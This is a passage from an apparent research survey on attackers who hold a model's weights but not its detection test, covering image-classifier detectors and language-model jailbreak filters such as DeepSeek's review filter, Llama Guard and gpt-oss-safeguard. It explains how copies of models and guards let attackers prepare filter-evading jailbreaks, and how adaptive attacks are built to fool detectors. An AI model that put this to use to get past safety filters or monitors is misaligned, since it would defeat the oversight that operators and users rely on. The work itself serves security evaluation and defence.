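To hide a detection test from someone who has the model, an operator must keep the test somewhere else. Usually the test runs on the operator's servers, while copies of the model exist outside them. In the example Dathathri and colleagues give for Neural Fingerprinting, customers send queries to a model in the cloud, and the operator shields the internal state of the computer that answers them.

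### A detector that runs in the cloud

Suppose an online marketplace sorts sellers' photos with the fingerprinted CIFAR-10 network, and an attacker wants the network to label a photo of a truck as an airplane. The attacker and the server both have the network's weights, but only the server has the 30 secret input changes, the expected output changes and the threshold.

| Step | Attacker | Marketplace |
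|---|---|---|
| Setup | Has nothing yet | Trains the model and stores the fingerprints |
| Copying | Obtains the weights | May not know that a copy exists |
| Preparation | Alters the photo, using the copy's outputs and gradients | Sees nothing, because no query reaches the server |
| Submission | Uploads the altered photo | Receives it like any other upload |
| Checking | Sees nothing | Runs the model 31 times and computes the mismatch for each class |
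| Answer | Receives a label or a rejection | Keeps the mismatch scores and a record of the upload |

The weights help the attacker most during preparation. The attacker can try as many alterations to a photo as they like and see which label the marketplace's model will give each one before uploading anything. An attacker without the weights has to run these trials through the server, where the marketplace can count them, limit them or block the account. Even with the weights, an attacker can't tell in advance whether the server will accept the photo, because that depends on values that never leave the server.

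Those values take up little space. Each of the 30 input changes has 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours in each of 32 × 32 pixels, so at four bytes per number they total about 370 kilobytes. The values are easy to keep on one machine, but a single stray backup would expose them.

### When the test runs on the attacker's device

An app that checks photos on the phone needs the fingerprints there too. Dathathri and colleagues say the defender should then assume the attacker can get the exact fingerprints, for example by reading the device's memory. Such an attacker has full white-box access. Encrypting the stored file would not prevent this access on an ordinary phone, which has to decrypt the fingerprints before it can add them to an image.

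Cryptography can sometimes let a device run part of a check without being able to read the result. *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) describes such a system for finding known images of child sexual abuse among photos that users upload to iCloud. The phone would compute a hash of each photo, a short code meant to stay the same when someone crops or compresses the image, and compare it with an encrypted database of hashes. It would then attach to the upload an encrypted result that the phone could not read. Apple's servers could read the matches only after an account exceeded a threshold, which Apple expected to set at 30 matches.

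Apple planned to ship the hashing program, NeuralHash, and the threshold with the operating system, where researchers could inspect them. It also planned a further check on its servers. According to Apple, as quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, a second, independent hash would reject harmless images that someone had altered to produce false matches. Anyone with a phone could study NeuralHash as closely as they liked but would have no copy of the second hash. This isn't quite the classifier case, because NeuralHash compares images with a list instead of labeling them, but the attacker is in much the same position.

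### How attackers get the weights

The simplest way for an attacker to get a model's weights is to download them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use them. It also runs the model as a service with its own safety filter, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. OpenAI cannot revoke access to weights after releasing them, as its *gpt-oss model card* acknowledges.

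Services built on openly released model weights are now common. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues write in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) that providers often deploy open models such as the Qwen and Kimi families. *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (2024) lists GitHub Models among the services that run open models. It also counts more than 500,000 language-model demos on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host applications, though some may rely on closed models.

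Many companies fine-tune a published model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, and may keep the result private. An attacker then has the public model but not the one in use. DeepSeek, for example, made several smaller models by fine-tuning open Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples, most of them generated with R1. It published these models, but if it had kept them private, outsiders would still have had the original Qwen and Llama models. *One Leak Away* (2025) studies attackers in this position and concludes that access to the public model increases the risk to models fine-tuned from it.

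How useful the copy is depends on how much the fine-tuning changed. Even quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, makes a deployed model slightly different from the published one. Aremu and colleagues allow for such differences. Their attacker has the public model's weights but can only query the deployed model, so strictly speaking, the attacker has a close approximation of the target.

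Weights also leak. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA models only to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later, someone posted a download link on a public forum. The leak included no private test because Meta had not given the researchers one. Theft from a company's servers is more dangerous for the defender because the thief may find the test on the same machine as the model.

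Finally, a company may ship the model to users and make the final decision on its servers. Google's Chrome browser does this to catch tech-support scams, web pages that try to convince visitors that their computer has a serious problem. Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025) explain the system in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*. When a page shows typical signs of a scam, such as the use of a browser function that takes control of the keyboard, Chrome runs Gemini Nano, a small language model on the user's device. The model reads the page and extracts signals such as the page's apparent purpose. Chrome sends these signals to Google's Safe Browsing servers, which combine them with other information about the site and decide whether the browser should show a warning.

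Google had reasons other than secrecy for splitting the work this way. According to Bawa and colleagues, the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, and a site can show Google's crawlers a different page from the one its victims see. The split also limits what a scammer can learn. Anyone can install Chrome and, with enough effort, study the model inside it, but they won't find the information that the servers add. Gemini Nano is itself part of the detector, so the scammer does have part of the test.

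### What keeps the setting in force

An attacker remains partial-whitebox only while their copy of the model matches the deployed one and they don't have access to the test. Either condition can fail after deployment.

The first fails if the company retrains the model and keeps the new weights private. Attackers with the old copy then have only a related model, and their adversarial examples have to transfer to the new one. Neural Fingerprinting requires retraining to change the fingerprints, so a defender who replaces a leaked set also makes every existing copy of the weights out of date.

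An experiment by Dathathri and colleagues suggests what an attacker loses without the weights. Their attacker knew the distribution of the fingerprints but had neither the fingerprints nor the weights, and trained three substitute models with fingerprints drawn from that distribution. Of the adversarial examples built against these substitutes, 45.1% failed to fool the real model. An attacker with the weights would have known which examples failed and discarded them.

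The test had an AUC of 0.947 on the examples that did transfer, compared with about 0.99 against standard attacks by someone with the weights. It probably did worse because the attacker without the weights used the stronger, rebalanced attack and aimed it at the substitute tests as well as the substitute models. Knowledge of the model and knowledge of the test help in different ways, so an attacker with less of one may still do more damage by using the other.

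Some papers on defending language models assume a fully black-box attacker. *GuardNet* (2025) proposes a filter placed in front of a language model, and assumes the attacker can send unlimited queries and read the responses but cannot see the model's parameters or anything inside the filter. This is reasonable if the developer has never released the model's weights. If a service uses a published model, the assumption underestimates the attacker, who can compute the model's internal values and gradients on their own copy.

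The second condition fails if the attacker gets the test. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) examines defences in this situation, which it calls the worst case for a deployed language model. One of them, JBShield, checks the model's hidden states (the values its inner layers compute) for signs of harmful and manipulative requests. The attacker has the model's weights, JBShield's calibration data and thresholds, and the directions it looks for in the hidden states. The attacker would have had to estimate any of these that had stayed on a private server.

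An attacker can also approximate a test that hasn't leaked, because a detector that reads the model's hidden states often uses patterns that others can find in the same weights. In *H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models* (2026), the attacker and the defender have identical weights. Each trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal values, using different data and random seeds. The attacker's probe serves as a substitute for the defender's test, and only the differences between the two probes remain secret.

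An attacker can also learn about a test from its verdicts, so it matters how much the service reveals. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) considers detectors for watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks in AI-generated text. It compares four levels of openness, in which an outsider gets nothing, a yes-or-no answer, one numerical score for the whole text, or a score for each token (a word or part of a word). The single score is nearly as useful to an attacker as the per-token scores. A company that keeps its detector's parameters secret but displays precise scores may therefore reveal much of what it meant to hide.

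### Language models behind private filters

Someone attacking a language model usually writes a new prompt instead of slightly altering an existing input. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. The detection test is a filter that checks the prompt, the response, the model's hidden states or some combination of these.

Let H be the set of harmful responses and f(x) the model's response to a prompt x. Write T(x, f(x)) = 1 if the filter flags the exchange and 0 if it does not. The attacker needs a prompt for which

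f(x) ∈ H and T(x, f(x)) = 0.

Aremu and colleagues use this goal and measure a filter's weakness by the evasion probability, Pr[T(x, f(x)) = 0 | f(x) ∈ H], at a fixed false positive rate. This equals one minus the true positive rate on harmful responses. The definition omits the limit ε because the prompt does not have to stay close to any original.

DeepSeek's service is a well-documented example of a published model behind a filter. After each exchange, the service compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the exchange to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with instructions that include eleven safety standards. The service then uses V3's review to decide whether to retract the exchange.

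DeepSeek tested R1 and V3 with and without this filter. It wrote 560 questions in Chinese on sensitive subjects, translated them into English, and asked all 1,120 without jailbreaks. It then randomly combined questions with templates from a collection of 2,232 jailbreaks. GPT-4o classified each response as safe, unsafe or a rejection, and its classifications matched those of human judges on more than 95% of a sample.

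| | Unsafe, plain questions | Unsafe, with jailbreaks | Rejected, plain questions | Rejected, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 25.4% | 46.5% |

The jailbreaks made R1 far less safe without the filter, but with it, they produced fewer unsafe responses than the plain questions did. This may be because the reviewing model's instructions begin with a warning about jailbreaks and role-playing. The templates came from a fixed collection, and DeepSeek does not report adapting them to the filter, so the results apply to an attacker who ignores it. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) similarly found that existing filters easily detected prompts from many attacks that succeed more than 90% of the time against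 a model alone.

The filter also made R1 reject far more of the plain questions. These questions were chosen to probe for unsafe answers, so their rejection rate is not a false positive rate and is weak evidence of how the filter would affect ordinary traffic.

DeepSeek released the weights of both models and published its filter's reviewing instructions in full, but kept the keyword list private. The list only selects exchanges for review. V3 then makes the judgment that leads to a retraction, so an outsider can reproduce that judgment as it worked when DeepSeek described it. As when a test is public but its threshold is secret, this attacker fits the definition of partial-whitebox even though the defender hides little. DeepSeek could hide more by changing the instructions without publishing the new version.

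### Which attackers meet the filter

DeepSeek's filter runs on the company's servers, so it doesn't cover people who run R1 on their own hardware. The rows without the filter apply to them. DeepSeek says jailbreaks are a worse problem for open models because local copies lack these controls, and it advises companies that build services on open models to add similar ones.

People who hold the weights can also change them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of how far someone could misuse gpt-oss, warns that further training may disable a model's safety behaviour and notes that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public. An attacker who wants only the model's knowledge therefore does not need to get past a company's filter, however well hidden it is.

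Defence papers are sometimes unclear on this point. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes an attacker who can run an open model locally and modify any part of it, then claims that guards before and after the model can also mitigate that attacker's jailbreaks. This can be true only when the attacker targets a copy that the defender runs, because an attacker can run their own copy without guards.

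The partial-whitebox setting matters when an attacker wants something that only the deployed system can provide. A shop's AI assistant may be able to read customer records or issue refunds, but a downloaded copy of its model has no access to the shop's accounts. A moderation service decides which posts appear on a site, so a spammer gains nothing by getting a post approved by a copy on their own computer. In both cases, the attacker uses the copy to prepare the attack but still has to send it to the real system.

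Attackers may also target the provider's computing power. *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* studies prompts that waste a provider's resources by making a model generate needlessly long responses. Using such a prompt on a private copy would waste only the attacker's own resources. Other attackers want to use the provider's hardware for themselves. Aremu and colleagues mention online spam as a misuse that hosting companies want to detect, and a spammer may find it cheaper to pay for a hosted model than to run one with hundreds of billions of parameters.

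Deployed systems often combine several models, and an attacker rarely has all of them. Collado and Stangl (2024) argue in *Keep on Swimming* that an attacker may need a stand-in for only one component to attack the whole system. A public model inside an otherwise private system can therefore give an attacker a useful starting point, even one who knows little about the other parts.

### Private filters and published guard models

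A company that deploys an open model has to supply its own filter. The gpt-oss model card warns developers that they may need extra safeguards to match the protections built into OpenAI's hosted products. Developers can train a private filter, pay for a hosted one, or download a guard model, which is a model trained to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard are widely used guard models with public weights.

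A company that relies on a downloaded guard gives the attacker the test, because the attacker can download the same guard. Aremu and colleagues point out that such a guard is deterministic, so a local copy with the same settings gives the same verdicts as the one in the service. The attacker can therefore prepare against both the model and the guard without the provider seeing it. If the guard is the entire test, the attacker has full white-box access. Keeping the guard's name secret helps only a little, because there are few popular guards to try. In Aremu and colleagues' experiments, attacks prepared against a substitute test evaded each of the three monitors that had no secret key at least 79% of the time, with the false positive rate set at 1%.

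OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents guard models with public weights and a separate policy that can stay private. A conventional safety classifier is trained on thousands of labeled examples without the policy behind the labels, so its weights contain whatever rule it has inferred. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead read a written policy together with each item and reason about whether the item violates it. Each company writes its own policy. A video-game forum might use one that covers posts about cheating, while a review site might use one that covers reviews that seem fake. Companies run the models on infrastructure they control, not through OpenAI's API or ChatGPT, so they can keep their policies private.

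However, keeping the policy private probably protects less than keeping the weights private. Sites usually publish rules for their users, so an attacker who has the guard already has much of the test. The attacker still lacks the policy's exact wording and doesn't know how the company acts on the guard's conclusions, which OpenAI leaves to each company. Experiments are needed to show whether small differences in wording change many verdicts.

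OpenAI's hosted filters reveal less. Developers can send text to its Moderation API and receive a classification, but not the classifier's weights. Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which OpenAI based gpt-oss-safeguard, is even more private. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out relevant content, which Safety Reasoner then examines. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power, which many smaller companies would struggle to afford.

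| Filter | Filter's weights | Policy | Who can run the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard | Public | Comes with the guard | Anyone |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Public | Each company's own, may be private | Anyone, but with their own policy |
| DeepSeek's filter | Public | Published, except the keyword list | Anyone can run the review step |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | Private | Inferred from labeled examples | Developers, through the API |
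| Safety Reasoner | Private | OpenAI's own | OpenAI |

Attackers can be at least partly method-aware even when a filter is private. Aremu and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI describe their monitoring systems openly, so a careful attacker will often know the general method and lack only the trained parameters.

Publishing a guard also helps companies, which can inspect it, adapt it and use it without sending their users' messages to another firm. But OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labeled examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. For a company with that much data, a private classifier may be more accurate and harder to copy, although the company will have to retrain it whenever the policy changes. A company with less data could fine-tune a public guard and keep the new weights private. The attacker would then have a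 model similar to the test instead of an exact copy.

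## Why so many defence papers assume this attacker

In the 2019 revision of *Detecting Adversarial Examples using Neural Fingerprinting*, Dathathri and colleagues call the grey-box setting "the most commonly studied" and say most earlier defences focused on it. They cite three examples (LID, PixelDefend and a detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance) but give no count of such defences.

### The three defences behind the claim

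LID stands for local intrinsic dimensionality, an estimate of how many dimensions the data around a point fill. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, compute it from the distances r₁ to r_k between an input and its k nearest neighbours among ordinary images:

LID(x) = −[(1/k) · Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k)]⁻¹

Neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimate of about 1.4, while neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give about 7.1. Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have higher values, because an attack can change an image in directions that real images don't vary in. They estimate LID in every layer of the classifier and combine the estimates with logistic regression, a simple classifier.

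Ma and colleagues ran their main tests with five standard attacks at default settings, so the results describe an attacker who is unaware of the detector. They say their main aim was to characterise adversarial examples, and that a pure defence would need stronger assumptions about the threat model. They also tried one adaptive attack, which added a penalty for high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) to the Carlini-Wagner objective. The attack failed on at least 95.7% of images when the detector used one layer, and on all of them when the detector used every layer. But the penalty covered only one layer in both cases, so the attack on the full detector did not target most of the layers it used.

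*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) uses a generative model trained to assign a probability to any image. Its detection test compares an input's probability with those of the N training images. If T training images are no more probable than the input, the score is (T + 1)/(N + 1), and a low score marks the input as suspicious. With 50,000 training images, an input that is more probable than only 499 of them scores 0.01. The purification method, also called PixelDefend, then moves each pixel slightly towards a more probable value and passes the result to the unchanged classifier.

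Song and colleagues state that their attackers have the classifier's weights. They also tried to attack the purification step and the classifier together by running BIM through both. The gradients vanished during backpropagation through such a deep network, and the attack left the images unchanged.

The third detector measures how far an input's features lie from those of the nearest class. For the features h(x) in one layer, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the score

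M(x) = max over c of −(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average feature vector of class c and Σ is a covariance matrix that all classes share. The matrix makes a deviation count for more in directions where the features normally vary little. A deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance if the variance in that direction is 4, but 16 if the variance is 0.25.

Lee and colleagues tested this detector on FGSM, BIM, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the classifier's boundary as flat and steps towards it. They do not specify what the attacker knows about the detector in these experiments, and none of the four attacks uses the detector. An attacker with the weights and the training images could compute every μ_c and Σ, so much of this test would not be secret if the dataset were public, as CIFAR-10 is.

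The main results for LID, PixelDefend and the Mahalanobis detector all concern attackers who use the classifier and ignore the defence. The three papers therefore support a loose version of the claim, but not the stricter version that the 2019 text implies. Just before making the claim, Dathathri and colleagues define the grey-box attacker as someone who knows the distribution of the fingerprints, and therefore knows the method. The main tests in the three papers include no such attacker.

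Three examples also can't show which setting is most common, and no published count appears to do so. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's count of 83 papers covers attacks, not defences. Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) write in *ATHENA* that researchers almost always test defences "in weak threat models", but they give no count.

### What other defence papers assumed

Six more papers, published between 2020 and 2022, widen the sample somewhat. One is Eniser and colleagues' paper on RAID, the detector that monitors randomly chosen neurons. Another is Meng and colleagues' paper on ATHENA, which combines the outputs of up to 72 classifiers into one label. Each classifier is trained on images transformed in a different way (e.g. rotated or denoised).

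Two of the others use autoencoders, networks that compress an input and reconstruct it. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (Vacanti and Van Looveren, 2020) flags an image if the classifier's output changes too much between the image and its reconstruction. *DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs the image from the classifier's own high-level features and flags it if the reconstruction differs too much from the original.

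The last two papers are *Adversarial Defense by Latent Style Transformations* (2020), whose detector uses edited copies of an image, and *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (2022), whose detector compares an image with its neighbours.

| Defence | Attacker who ignores the defence | Attack that uses the defence |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, Song and colleagues | Has the classifier | Tried on purification, failed |
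| LID, Ma and colleagues | Has the classifier | Tried, mostly failed |
| Mahalanobis detector, Lee and colleagues | Has the classifier, though the paper does not spell this out | Not in the main experiments |
| RAID, Eniser and colleagues | Has the classifier | Defined, but the main tests use static attackers |
| ATHENA, Meng and colleagues | Has the undefended classifier | Tried, succeeded at a cost |
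| Autoencoder detector, Vacanti and Van Looveren | Has the classifier | Tried |
| *Adversarial Defense by Latent Style Transformations* | Has the classifier | Tried, the most effective attack in the paper |
| DAFAR, Liu and colleagues | Has the classifier | Defined, but not the main case |
| *Be Your Own Neighborhood* | Has the classifier | Tried with two attacks |

All nine papers include an attacker who ignores the defence, and in at least six of them the researchers also tried an attack that takes it into account. The papers are not a random sample, so we can't infer much about the field from these proportions. But they show that researchers can use this attacker for their main results and still test one who accounts for the defence.

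ATHENA doesn't quite fit the partial-whitebox definition. Its unaware attacker has the weights of an undefended classifier, but the deployed system uses other classifiers trained on transformed images, so the attacker's adversarial examples have to transfer to those.

### Ready-made attacks work for any add-on detector

Much of the setting's appeal is practical. Lee and colleagues can add their detector to almost any trained classifier without retraining it. To test such a detector, a researcher runs published attack code against a trained classifier, saves the altered images and computes the detector's score for each. Ma and colleagues took four of their five attacks from the public library CleverHans and used Carlini and Wagner's own code for the fifth. Vacanti and Van Looveren used another library, Foolbox.

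The altered images do not depend on the detector, so one set can test any number of detectors. Lee and colleagues compared three detectors on two networks, three datasets and four attacks, which takes 24 sets of altered images. If each detector were tested against attacks designed for it, the same comparison would take 72 sets, plus the work of designing the attacks.

Tests that use default attack settings may miss changes that even an attacker unaware of the detector could easily make. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune the attacks to be as strong as possible. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples*, added tests at different confidence levels and with adversarial examples made for another network. They found LID ineffective on the examples made for the other network and concluded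 that it has limited ability to characterise adversarial examples.

### Test procedures pass from paper to paper

Once one group has published a test procedure, others have good reasons to repeat it. Ma and colleagues built on code that Feinman and colleagues released with their detectors. They also kept the practice of mixing randomly noisy images with ordinary ones, so that a detector gets no credit for flagging harmless noise. Lee and colleagues followed both papers when they split the data and trained their detector.

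Lee and colleagues also borrowed a test in which the detector is trained only on FGSM examples and then tested on other attacks. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) repeats that test with the same four attacks. The test can be demanding, but it only measures how well a detector handles attacks that the defender didn't expect. A paper can therefore test "unknown attacks" without considering an attacker who expects the detector.

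Dathathri and colleagues used Ma and colleagues' code for the detectors they compared with Neural Fingerprinting, and chose their test images in the same way. They may also have reused some results, since all five of their AUCs for LID on CIFAR-10 match figures in Ma and colleagues' tables to a hundredth of a percentage point. Four of the matching figures are for a detector trained on FGSM examples, and the fifth is for one trained on the attack it was tested on. Fresh runs on another network would be unlikely to reproduce all five.

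Shared procedures are meant to make results comparable, but they only partly succeed. LID's AUC against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 was 0.99 in Ma and colleagues' tests and 0.82 when Lee and colleagues tested LID on a different network. The assumption about the attacker does carry over reliably, because a group that adopts the standard list of attacks also adopts an attacker who ignores the detector, perhaps without deciding to.

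### An adaptive attack has to fit the defence

An attack designed against a detector needs a formula that rewards fooling the classifier and the detector at once. Carlini and Wagner say that writing this formula is the most difficult step, and they warn that the obvious choice often makes a defence look much stronger than it is.

Their attack on Gong and colleagues' detector shows what the work involves. The classifier has N labels and a logit Z_F(x)ᵢ for each. A separate network outputs a single number, Z_D(x), which is positive if it judges the input to be adversarial. Carlini and Wagner combine the two into an imaginary classifier G with N + 1 labels, the last of which means "adversarial":

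- G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for the N ordinary labels
- G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ

Suppose the highest ordinary logit is 8, for "truck". If Z_D is 0.5, the extra logit is 12, and G outputs "adversarial". If Z_D is −0.5, the extra logit is 4, and G outputs "truck". An attacker who makes G output "airplane" has therefore fooled the classifier and passed the detector. Carlini and Wagner chose this form because it is mostly linear, which keeps the values in a range their optimiser can handle. The attack succeeded every time on MNIST, with an average L2 change of 2.31, compared with 2.05 against the undefended network.

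This formula applies only to detectors that have a second network. To attack Feinman and colleagues' density detector, Carlini and Wagner had to penalise low density scores. A researcher who compares five detectors may need to design five formulas, and can't be sure whether an attack failed because the detector is strong or because the formula is poor.

Even a suitable formula may target the wrong part of the defence. The informed attack in Vacanti and Van Looveren's paper is designed to make the classifier mislabel the reconstructed image. This suits their system when it replaces the labels of flagged images with corrected ones. If the system rejected flagged images instead, the attacker would need the classifier to give the same wrong answer before and after reconstruction.

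Attacking a defended model can also take a lot of computing time. Song and colleagues' attempt to attack PixelDefend took about ten hours for 100 images on one graphics processor. At that speed, the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 would take about six weeks. Meng and colleagues measured the extra time needed to attack ATHENA, using 22 classifiers that vote on the label. They tested it on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. Their attack altered each image until it fooled enough of the classifiers or reached a limit on the size of the change.

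| Largest change allowed, relative to the image | Time per image | Compared with an unaware attack | Altered images that fooled ATHENA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Under 2 seconds | About 10 times as long | 7.4% |
| 27.5% | 34 seconds | 170 times as long | 71.8% |

Meng and colleagues count the 34 seconds it takes to alter an image as protection, but that is little time for someone who needs only one. It matters more to researchers, who need hundreds of altered images for every setting they test. The size of the change is a better argument for the defence, because Meng and colleagues found that people would probably notice the most heavily altered images.

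### The reasons that researchers give

Convenience and habit explain much of the pattern, but some researchers also defend the choice. In their DAFAR paper, Liu and colleagues concentrate on an attacker who has the classifier but is unaware of the defence. They argue that real attackers rarely learn everything about a deployed system, citing confidentiality and the way companies package their software.

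This argument doesn't support the attacker that Liu and colleagues chose. If confidentiality and packaging hide the defence, they should usually hide the classifier too, which would make the attacker black-box. Liu and colleagues also leave DAFAR out of the threat model because a company can install or remove it without affecting the classifier, but that doesn't determine what an attacker can find out. A better reason for assuming this attacker would be that the classifier is public, or that the company ships it to users and keeps the test on a server.

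Meng and colleagues have a different reason for assuming an unaware attacker, which they call the weakest of their threat models. Like Carlini and Wagner, they use it as a first test, because a defence that fails here will also fail against attackers who know more. Researchers can therefore discard bad defences with little effort, but a defence that passes still needs harder tests. Meng and colleagues ran those too, including ones in which the attacker knows every transformation and how the system combines the answers.

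Success may also be easier to report in this setting. Vacanti and Van Looveren observe that some defences had shown promising results on simple datasets against attackers who know only the model, while effective and practical defences against fully informed attackers were "still out of reach". They don't present this as a motive, but a group with a new detector has an incentive to emphasise the setting in which it works.

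### Should the attacker know the defence?

Critics of the convention argue that a defence should be tested against an attacker who knows about it. Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors with this knowledge and evaded all ten, and they recommend their full set of tests as a minimum for new defences. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, also says a detector should deal with all three of Carlini and Wagner's adversaries, from zero-knowledge to perfect-knowledge. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) uses the same three categories.

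One argument for testing against a fully informed attacker is that security against that attacker implies security against weaker ones, as Vacanti and Van Looveren note. One successful test could therefore replace several, and the result would still hold if the detector leaked.

Song and colleagues gave three practical reasons to think that informed attacks on PixelDefend would be hard: the vanishing gradients and long running time, the difficulty of optimising the generative model's probabilities, and the separate training of that model and the classifier. They released their code and invited others to try. About four months later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reported an attack that reduced the protected classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%, with changes of at most 0.031 per pixel. Song and colleagues had reported 46% against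 standard attacks of the same size. They had mistaken the difficulty that the gradients caused for one particular attack for a property of the defence.

This result refutes any claim that PixelDefend withstands informed attackers. It does not show how well the defence works while its generative model stays secret, because Athalye and colleagues' 9% figure comes from attackers who knew the defence. The figure also measures only purification, not the separate detection test.

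A defender can reply that some attackers really do lack the test, as when it runs on a company's servers, and that a worst-case result understates the protection against them. This fairly answers the claim that hidden tests are never worth studying. It is also compatible with Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guide to evaluation, which asks for a stated threat model so that others can try to contradict the claim. A paper can limit its claim to attackers without the test if it does so explicitly. Lee and colleagues did not state such a limit for their experiments, so it is unclear whether an informed attack that evaded their detector would contradict their claims.

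But even if a company keeps its trained networks private, realistic tests should include an attacker who knows the defence method. Liu and colleagues have published how DAFAR works, so an attacker who suspects that a company uses it can read the paper and build a copy. Designing tests with this attacker takes almost as much work as designing a fully informed attack. Running only standard attacks on the classifier avoids that work but leaves this attacker out.

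### Signs of change since 2018

Several later papers report results for both kinds of attacker. *Adversarial Defense by Latent Style Transformations* includes attacks on the classifier and detector together. Against these attacks on a dataset of faces, its detector still had an overall accuracy above 80% and a false positive rate below 20%, which could mean rejecting almost one ordinary image in five.

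By 2022, researchers also had a ready-made attack on detectors. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* tests its detector with Orthogonal-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent designed for systems with detectors. Using such an attack avoids some of the design work that made adaptive tests laborious, though a general attack can still fail for reasons specific to one detector. The paper's main score is the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, as Carlini and Wagner advised.

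*CARE* (2024), a framework for testing the classifiers that security products use to detect threats, focuses on adaptive attackers. It has a separate category, "transparent-box", for attackers who know both the model and its defences. Work from 2026 on language models, including *Revisiting JBShield* and Aremu and colleagues' study, also covers attackers who prepare for the defence.

The older practice continued alongside these changes, for example in RAID (2020) and DAFAR (2021). None of these examples is an image detector from 2025 or 2026, so they can't show what is usual for such detectors today.

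## Attackers who do not know about the test

The usual experiment on a detector uses adversarial examples made only to fool the classifier, so its result describes an unaware attacker.

A detector that fails against attackers who do not know about it also fails against better-informed attackers, at least for the size of change and false positive rate tested, because they can run the same attack. Detecting the uninformed attackers is necessary for security but not sufficient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out that one successful attack shows that a defence can be bypassed, whereas a defender has to show that no attack succeeds.

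*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies heavily altered images to which the model still gives the original label. A test based on the Mahalanobis distance, set to a false positive rate of 5%, caught all of these images when the attack ignored the test, but the attack evaded it completely when it also kept that distance small.

### Carlini and Wagner's tests in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection schemes from the first seven papers on the subject. Their zero-knowledge attacker ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the undefended classifier, with a target label for each image. If a detector needed adversarial examples for training, they generally used examples from this same attack. That favours the defender, who in practice may not know which attack to expect. Even so, they judged six of the ten schemes much less effective than people had believed.

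The table gives the share of adversarial examples that each detector caught, with the false positive rate where one was reported. It leaves out a scheme that simplifies images before classifying them, which was tested only against informed attackers.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class in the classifier (Grosse) | 98.5% | 70%, with 40% false positives |
| Separate network (Gong) | 98% | 70%, with 40% false positives |
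| Network that reads inner layers (Metzen) | Not reported | 81%, with 28% false positives |
| Principal components of the pixels | Detects the attack | No detectable difference |
| Principal components of inner layers, first stage | 62%, with 37% false positives | 56%, with 40% false positives |
| Statistical comparison of batches (Grosse) | Misses batches of 100 | Misses batches of 10,000 |
| Kernel density (Feinman) | Detects the attack | Fails |
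| Dropout (Feinman) | 75% | 95% |
| Blurring the image | 80% lose their wrong label | Not reported |

These results are too old to show much about how well current detectors work, but they are still useful for understanding the experiment itself.

On MNIST, the extra-class detector missed only 1.5% of adversarial images, and the network labeled half of those correctly, so fewer than one attack in 100 succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the same design had to reject two in five ordinary images to catch 70% of the adversarial ones. Neither Grosse's group nor Gong's had claimed that their detectors would work on CIFAR-10, but a reader who saw only the MNIST figures could easily have assumed they would.

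Detection rates depend on the attack as much as on the images. Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples, far better than its result in the table. On MNIST, the dropout detector caught 96% of examples from those two weak attacks but only 75% from the stronger one. It caught 95% on CIFAR-10, the best result on that dataset, but Carlini and Wagner do not give the corresponding false positive rate.

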